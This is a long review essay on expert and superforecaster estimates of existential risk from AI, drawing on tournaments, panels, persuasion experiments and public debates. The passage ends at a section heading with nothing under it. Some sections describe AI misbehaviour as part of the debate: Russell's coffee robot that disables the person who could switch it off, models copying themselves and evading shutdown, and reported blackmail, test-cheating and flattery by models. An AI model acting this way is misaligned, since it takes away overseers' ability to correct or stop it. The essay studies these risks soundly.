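From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants had to state their estimates and defend them to others. Of these, 89 were superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its design in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

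Participants first made forecasts privately, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers next combined these teams, and in the last stage each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

Rewarding accuracy about the year 2100 is hard because few participants will be alive then. For dates after 2030, the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", as Rose Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer they came. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners received cash. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, even if everybody shares the same mistake.

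These are the median forecasts for AI from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
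| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Nuclear experts' estimate for extinction by nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters', so AI specialists weren't unusual in being more worried about their own subject. This pattern would appear if people who were already worried about a risk were more likely to specialize in it, but also if specialists understood the risk better.

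The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so some of the disagreement can't be specific to AI. A general sense that the world is fragile or resilient would explain this pattern better than closeness to any one technology.

Both groups put the risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004 percent by 2100. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so forecasters can all start from the same record. The reference class explanation predicts this agreement, but the agreement is also consistent with selection, since hardly anyone joins a field out of fear of asteroids.

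Despite their differences, both groups gave AI the largest share when Hadshar's colleagues asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

### Comparisons the teams made

Each team summarized its members' arguments, which drew on different reference classes. Skeptics cited earlier predictions of AGI that had failed. One team cited the history of attacks on computer systems to argue that criminals and hostile states would sabotage AGI and delay it. More worried participants extrapolated from decades of growth in computing power, or pointed out that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to.

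One team compared AGI with a more capable species and still concluded that extinction was unlikely. It argued that people haven't exterminated raccoons, which pose little threat to them, and that an AGI would have as little reason to hunt down remote tribes in Papua New Guinea. The argument has some force, since extinction in this tournament meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. But it doesn't show that people would keep control, because raccoons have no say in what people do with the forest. A superforecaster could put the chance of extinction at 0.38 percent and the chance of permanent disempowerment, which the question left out, much higher.

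Showing people a list of odds for comparison can greatly change their estimates. In the experiment Grace cites, which listed the odds of rare events, the public's estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2 percent to one in 30 million. When Karger's team removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the new lowest, so they were probably expressing "very unlikely" rather than calculating a probability. The team had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

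### Four months of argument

The discussions changed few minds. Between the first stage and the last, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' fell from 6 to 3 percent. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he puts little weight on the change, partly because the experts may have been reacting to news rather than to the superforecasters. The experts' median may also have fallen because the most worried experts dropped out, not because anyone was persuaded. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51 percent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters.

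Some exchanges made no progress. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Some participants later complained about the format. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said feedback often took more than a week. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in detail.

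The organizers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), give a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

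The second finding suggests that worried people had misjudged opinion outside their own circle. The first is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who expects slow change now and abrupt change later would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. As Karger said in the interview, a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start.

### Who the AI experts were

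The AI experts' 3 percent estimate does not represent the opinion of working engineers. The organizers advertised through existential risk organizations, university departments, company labs, blogs and Twitter, then chose the applicants with the most expertise. Those chosen included some well-published researchers from leading labs. But about 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and 44 percent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk. Few randomly chosen engineers would have done either. As a group, the experts probably resembled Field's safety researchers more than the conference authors in Grace's survey.

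Most of the superforecasters had neither built AI nor made a career of arguing about it, and they were the least worried group in the tournament. Distance from the technology evidently doesn't produce alarm by itself. But like the experts, the superforecasters chose whether to take part. Three told Karger they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Karger also suspects that some of the most alarmed experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

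### The questions that have been answered

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts (on questions in their own fields) were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

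Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

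In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI benchmark results that later occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. General pessimism about technology can't explain these low figures, because both groups expected too much progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air. A forecaster who treated "new technologies" as a single reference class would have underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in these climate technologies.

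These results favor the experts on AI progress, but they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because a single surge in language models accounts for much of the table. If we count that surge as one surprise, it was about two and a half times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favor the experts by about 72 to 28 on how fast AI improves.

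Applying the same weights to extinction forecasts would assume that people who forecast progress well also judge the danger well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their long-range risk estimates were all close to zero. But the most and least worried participants had made similar short-range forecasts, so the results could hardly have separated them by accuracy, and the finding doesn't show that good judgment is useless for long-range questions.

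A test of a much more worried group had a similar result. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed predictions that 421 people made about AI in 2025. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts were close on most of the five technical benchmarks, but their median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected machines that capable by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

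*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned before the tournament began that existential risk is poorly suited to forecasting contests, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. Some better indicators will be available in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

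### The expert panel in 2026

The institute has since started a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and covered major risks.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, so it is hard to dismiss them as people who always expect little to happen. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both belong to the earlier table's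 class of software faults, where everyone agrees that harm is common.

The panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, over 800 million at today's population, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

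| Median expert's estimate of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's threshold is far higher than the one in the University of Queensland and MIT's Delphi study. That study defined a catastrophe as anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Delphi experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue.

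The panel includes AI scientists and industry leaders alongside economists and policy researchers, so its forecasts could be used to compare practitioners with everyone else. But the institute's account of the ninth wave reports a single median for all of its experts, so readers can't tell whether industry members are much calmer or much more alarmed than policy researchers.

### How much depends on speed

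If the experts' two scenarios were the only possibilities and everyone accepted their estimates, people could still disagree about which scenario was coming. Someone who gave rapid progress a 10 percent chance would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8 percent, while someone who gave it a 90 percent chance would put the risk at 9.2 percent, about three times as high. Even if each person were certain of a different scenario, their estimates would differ only fivefold, so disagreement about the speed of progress alone can't explain the gap between estimates of 0.4 percent and 15 percent.

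Speed matters more for near dates. By 2030, the panel's rapid estimate is more than 12 times its slow one. The tournament shows the same pattern between groups. The AI experts' estimate of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, as one would expect if part of the dispute is about when and not whether. (The 2030 figures are so small that the 200 is very rough.)

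The panel's scenarios also differ in the kind of AI they describe, not only in the speed of progress. Respondents may have thought of a capable assistant as a new technology, and of a machine that surpasses the best humans at everything as a more capable group. If so, some of the fivefold difference comes from the change of reference class and not from the timetable. In their written reasons, though, they mostly said that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

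The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about capability than about risk. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected one in 2060. Their forecasts of when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers were 12 years apart. They disagreed far more about whether AI would transform the economy. Experts saw a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters saw a 2 or 3 percent chance. Superforecasters tended to expect regulation and gradual adoption to intervene.

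In a follow-up question, the organizers told participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, without naming AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent, up from 0.225 percent for extinction caused by AI, and the AI experts' median was 6 percent, up from 2 percent. Hadshar presents these increases as a sign that the forecasts are sensitive to timing. But some or all of the increase may come from the change of question, because superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1 percent and the tournament's experts as a whole had put it at 6 percent. Either way, the AI experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, down from about nine times. An adversarial collaboration in 2023 went on to look for the source of this gap.

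Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's experts are a broader group than the AI experts of 2022, so these dates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But if superforecasters are still much less worried about extinction than experts are, it can't be because they expect slower progress.

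## Experiments that expose people to opposing arguments

If practitioners worry less about AI because they have not encountered the arguments for worrying, explaining those arguments to people new to the subject should raise their risk estimates toward those of people who already knew it. Field favors this explanation, suggesting that skepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

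The corresponding explanation for theorists is that they worry more because they don't know how the systems work. If so, they should worry less after learning more machine learning. Jacob Coxon trained frontier models and is as alarmed as most theorists, which is some evidence against this explanation, but one person can't settle the matter. The main experiments on exposure to arguments have not tested it by teaching machine learning to worried theorists.

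### Five minutes of reading

Field's survey included a small randomized experiment. After rating the survey's nine statements, respondents spent less than five minutes reading one of four passages and then rated the statements again. The passages came from:

- Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, which summarizes the worry about alignment.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that focuses on other technologies.
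- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid scenario in the near future.
- A *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it doesn't mention AGI or existential risk.

Afterward, respondents agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field calls these changes minor, and they were not statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *Wired* article had similar effects, so the arguments may have contributed nothing to the changes.

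The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If people's ratings before and after the reading had a correlation of 0.8, a passage would have had to shift opinion by about 0.6 points more than the control for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a shift of about 0.4 points, which would close a quarter of the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated.

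Field takes the lack of movement as a sign of robust worldviews, but the test was too weak to distinguish a robust worldview from a small change of mind. The written comments are more informative. One respondent found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, pointing out that Moore's law, extended far enough, would imply impossibly small transistors. These respondents had understood the argument and thought it was bad, so more reading of the same kind would probably not have persuaded them.

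### An evening lecture

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found larger shifts in a very different audience. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

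Of about 180 people who came, 129 completed a survey beforehand and 113 completed one afterward. Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, which overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

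| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates moved the most, as the unfamiliarity explanation predicts. It also predicts that newcomers would start out less worried, but estimates before the talk were similar at every level of familiarity. Afterward, the people who had known least about the subject tended to give the highest estimates. They had just heard the case for AI risk from one of its leading advocates, while the more experienced people had probably heard both the case and the replies before. The fall in estimates among self-described experts is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

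The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that Grace found among machine learning authors, although the question about unimpeded companies invited higher answers. Ninety-three percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and the audience survey didn't identify people who build AI. The event therefore shows how interested members of the public respond, but provides little evidence about practitioners.

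Some of the shift may also be due to who answered the second survey. If the 40 people who answered only the first had kept their original estimates, the average rise would drop from 6.4 to about 4.4 points. The study had no comparison group and no later follow-up. One of its co-authors gave the talk, and anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree with a speaker but don't remove it.

Participants, especially the newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. The increase in confidence also fits Harry Collins's idea that distance makes people more certain.

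### Eight weeks of argument

An hour may be too short to change a settled opinion. Scott Alexander similarly suspected that many participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had never really engaged with the arguments about extinction and had too many other questions to consider. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly with people who disagree, to find what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

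The institute recruited 11 skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, so the study mainly tests whether generalist forecasters, rather than engineers, change their minds. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

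The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere and read essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group in which the two tried to summarize each other's views.

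Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, mostly for reasons unrelated to the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

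Unfamiliarity with the opposing arguments can't easily explain why the skeptics held firm. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents wrote. But as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the skeptics left out the concerned group's argument that survival would require many things to go right.

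Such stubbornness is common in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars reported whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs during a joint study. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave complicated answers.

### Questions that might close the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change a person's risk estimate. They and the organizers proposed roughly 250, most about events before the end of 2030. For the most promising ones, each person estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

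The best candidate was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. Here are two participants' forecasts, under the aliases Rosenberg and colleagues gave them.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
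| Estimate of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If METR reports these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael grows from 22.7 to about 30 points, because Yael becomes more worried and Blake hardly changes. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues assume a 22 percent chance that METR reports the abilities, a compromise between the pair's forecasts. This makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the question closes 5.35 percent of the disagreement.

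Yael should not expect the gap to shrink, because the two possible estimates, weighted by the chances Yael gives them, average 22.9 percent, which is Yael's current estimate. The same is true of anyone with consistent forecasts, since a person who expected to become less worried should already be less worried. A question can therefore close a wide gap only if two people disagree about what will happen but broadly agree about what each outcome would mean for the risk.

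Few of the questions met both conditions. The table gives each group's median forecast for some of them, and the expected effect on the disagreement for the median pair of opponents.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Skeptics | Effect on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group reports the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | Closes 5.4% |
| A general-purpose robot assembles a complicated model car | 20% | 5% | Closes 2.8% |
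| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | Closes 2.1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 30% | 5% | Closes 2.0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | Closes 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | Widens 2.0% |
| The world economy grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | Widens 5.3% |
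| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | Widens 10.3% |

Only 22 people participated, so many of these rankings could be due to chance. They also date from early 2023, so the probabilities are a poor guide to what either group would expect today.

Answers to the question about economic growth show why people who agree about AI's progress might still disagree about its danger. The groups strongly disagreed about whether such growth would occur, and they were also divided about what it would mean. If it occurred, ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four neither. Some thought that an AI capable of driving such growth would be dangerous, while others thought the growth would prove that people could control it.

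Trust was another obstacle. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 percent, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. Even a METR report of dangerous abilities would raise the median skeptic's estimate only from 0.1 to 1 percent.

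### The long run and the burden of proof

Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost every economically relevant field by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. Skeptics expected robotics to lag behind, people to keep doing a long tail of tasks, and society to respond to early signs of danger.

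The disagreement was smaller over a thousand years and for a broader set of outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and very low well-being.

| Median probability of a severe outcome from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

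(The first three rows don't add up to the last because they are medians of separate answers.) Many of the skeptics therefore did see danger from AI, but they thought it would come later and would probably fall short of extinction. The study's definition of an existential catastrophe also favored low estimates, since it required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years and left out loss of control if most people survived. But the definition can't explain most of the gap, because when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median estimate was 32 percent and the skeptics' was 1 percent.

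The groups also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a century, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside machines smarter than themselves.

The outcome a person treats as the default affects the arithmetic. In Carlsmith's six-step argument, giving each step a probability of 80 percent results in a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. But if six things must go right for humanity to survive, and each has a probability of 80 percent, the chance of survival is 26 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 74 percent. Two people can therefore give every step the same probability and still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely.

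Readers of the institute's summary argued over whether this excuses the concerned group's reliance on long chains of reasoning. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory, while a skeptic can just say that it has never happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That objection is reasonable but limited, because superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next two years, and they underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

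### Why people moved so little

The shifts at Harvard look much larger than those among the skeptics partly because the groups started at different probabilities. Bayes' rule works on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The rise in the Harvard mean multiplied the odds by about 1.3. The skeptics' move from 0.10 to 0.12 percent multiplied their odds by 1.2, and the concerned group's decrease divided theirs by about 1.3. These rough group figures suggest that the Harvard talk was not much more powerful than the other discussions. Raising a skeptic from 0.1 to 20 percent would require multiplying the odds by 250.

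Strong prior views are therefore a large part of the explanation, though this doesn't explain where those views came from. Lack of time may explain Field's result, but it is a poor explanation for people who spent 80 hours on the question. Mistrust clearly mattered in the adversarial collaboration, where each group planned to give more weight to changes of mind on its own side than on the other.

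The arguments may also be too weak to justify a large shift. Skeptics repeatedly said that theory without real examples didn't persuade them, and their own appeals to slow historical change didn't persuade the concerned group either. Well-chosen evidence can change people's minds on other subjects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* discusses experiments in which a chatbot answered believers' own reasons for accepting a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. But conspiracy theories usually concern past events, about which a chatbot can cite facts, while there is no record of how superintelligent machines behave.

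### Persuasion is weak evidence of truth

Even a large shift would not show that an argument was sound. The Harvard audience heard some counterarguments, but no second speaker had 13 minutes to argue that AI is safe, and such a speaker might have moved people back. An AI Impacts survey of about 570 people suggests how much counterarguments can matter. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that arguments for AI risk raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percent when they appeared alone. When counterarguments appeared alongside them, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The size of the shift also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

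An argument can fail to persuade for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as the reputation of the person making it. Whether its predictions come true is a better test than whether it changes minds. If developers had to disable a model because it was acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, that would support instrumental convergence even if no experiment had persuaded anyone of it.

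## What the two sides argue in public debates

If skeptics held the same views after 80 hours with the opposing arguments, the two sides probably disagree about something more basic than the individual arguments. Public debates help show what it is, because each side has to answer the other's objections. The two sides can disagree about the facts of present systems, how far those facts extend to stronger systems, or which side has the burden of proof. Debaters often switch between these questions without noticing.

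### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article arguing that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. LeCun shared it on Facebook, where Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

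Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1 percent chance of using the switch. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is the better choice. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct, which makes this about the simplest possible case of instrumental convergence.

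LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would leave out a safeguard. In this example, any penalty above 0.01 for harming the person would make the robot leave them alone. Zador added that people would retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5 percent chance that someone would destroy the robot before it got the coffee, pressing it would be worth only 0.95.

Both replies change the problem without showing a mistake in Russell's calculation, and Russell doubted that designers could think of every necessary change in advance. A robot with a penalty for harming people might still lock them out of the room with its off switch. When Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around the switch without harming anyone, Russell answered that researchers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

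LeCun thought designers could fix problems they hadn't foreseen by adding new terms to a machine's objective, much as societies pass laws, and by building specialized machines to stop other machines that went wrong. Russell pointed to social media systems that maximize clicks, and LeCun answered that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier. LeCun saw this as ordinary correction, but Russell thought it proved his own point, since a company full of experts had given a powerful system the wrong objective.

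Russell and LeCun agreed about what Facebook had done but disagreed about whether people could make the same kind of correction to a system more capable than themselves, a question that requires extrapolating from current systems. LeCun thought it was too early to ask. He wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, they were arguing about "the sex of angels". Russell replied that people can see the trouble with a fixed objective without knowing how a future machine will pursue it.

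Bengio suspected that the dispute was partly about acceptable risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not be. More technical evidence would not settle whether the remaining 0.1 percent is tolerable.

A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, doubts that anyone in the thread significantly changed their mind. Bengio, who was in the middle at the time, took the problem seriously but didn't expect such machines soon. He agreed with LeCun that this was quite different from the "terminator scenarios" in the media.

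### The Munk Debate

Four years later, on June 22, 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT argued in a Toronto debate for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute opposed them, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). The forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution before the speeches.

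The resolution specified neither a probability nor a date. If the risk is 3 percent, Bengio and Tegmark could reasonably call AI an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell could reasonably say that it will probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Audience members who agreed that the risk was 3 percent could also have voted on opposite sides.

In the discussion under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one commenter recalled Mitchell arguing that talk of existential risk was "ungrounded speculation" because past fears had been overblown. This is mainly an argument about the burden of proof. If earlier scares are the reference class, those who fear AI have to show why this case is different. A record of false alarms is a good reason to start from a low estimate of the risk, but it can't show that the estimate should be zero.

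### Trained behavior and hidden drives

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a far stronger claim than the resolution in Toronto. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Engineers start a modern AI model as billions of random numbers, which an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts until the outputs improve. They don't design the model part by part, and nobody can predict from the finished numbers how it will behave in every situation.

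Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that training shapes behavior directly but motives only indirectly. Evolution led humans to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. A model that learned to win people's approval might likewise end up with a drive that, given more power, it could satisfy better by doing something useless or terrible for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think safe drives are a vanishingly small share of the possibilities. They also think a superintelligence with any other drives would defeat humanity, and that this is predictable in the same way that anyone can predict, without knowing the moves, that a strong chess program will beat a human player.

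*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), one of the sharpest replies, came from the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents. It argues that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. The paper compares training with upbringing instead. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too.

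That is a strong objection to treating the sucralose story as a forecast. The comparison with upbringing also has a weakness, because children are born with social instincts that a network that starts as random numbers lacks. Neither analogy can show how reliably a particular training method gives a model the motives its developers want.

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the behavior of current models. An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of bad behavior, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares regard these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior is rare and resembles human failings, and that millions of people use these systems every day without catching them plotting.

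Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the friendly conversations, because developers trained the models to sound friendly and the models would do so whatever their underlying drives were. To Barnett and colleagues, this is like suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies means to poison the office. The comparison is effective because everyone knows that coworkers rarely poison one another, but nobody has a similar record for machines smarter than people. But the appendix is weak evidence too, because a model could pick up blackmail and flattery from human writing without having a hidden aim. This part of the dispute is about present systems, so better methods for examining a model's internal workings could help resolve it.

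### Many corrections or a single try

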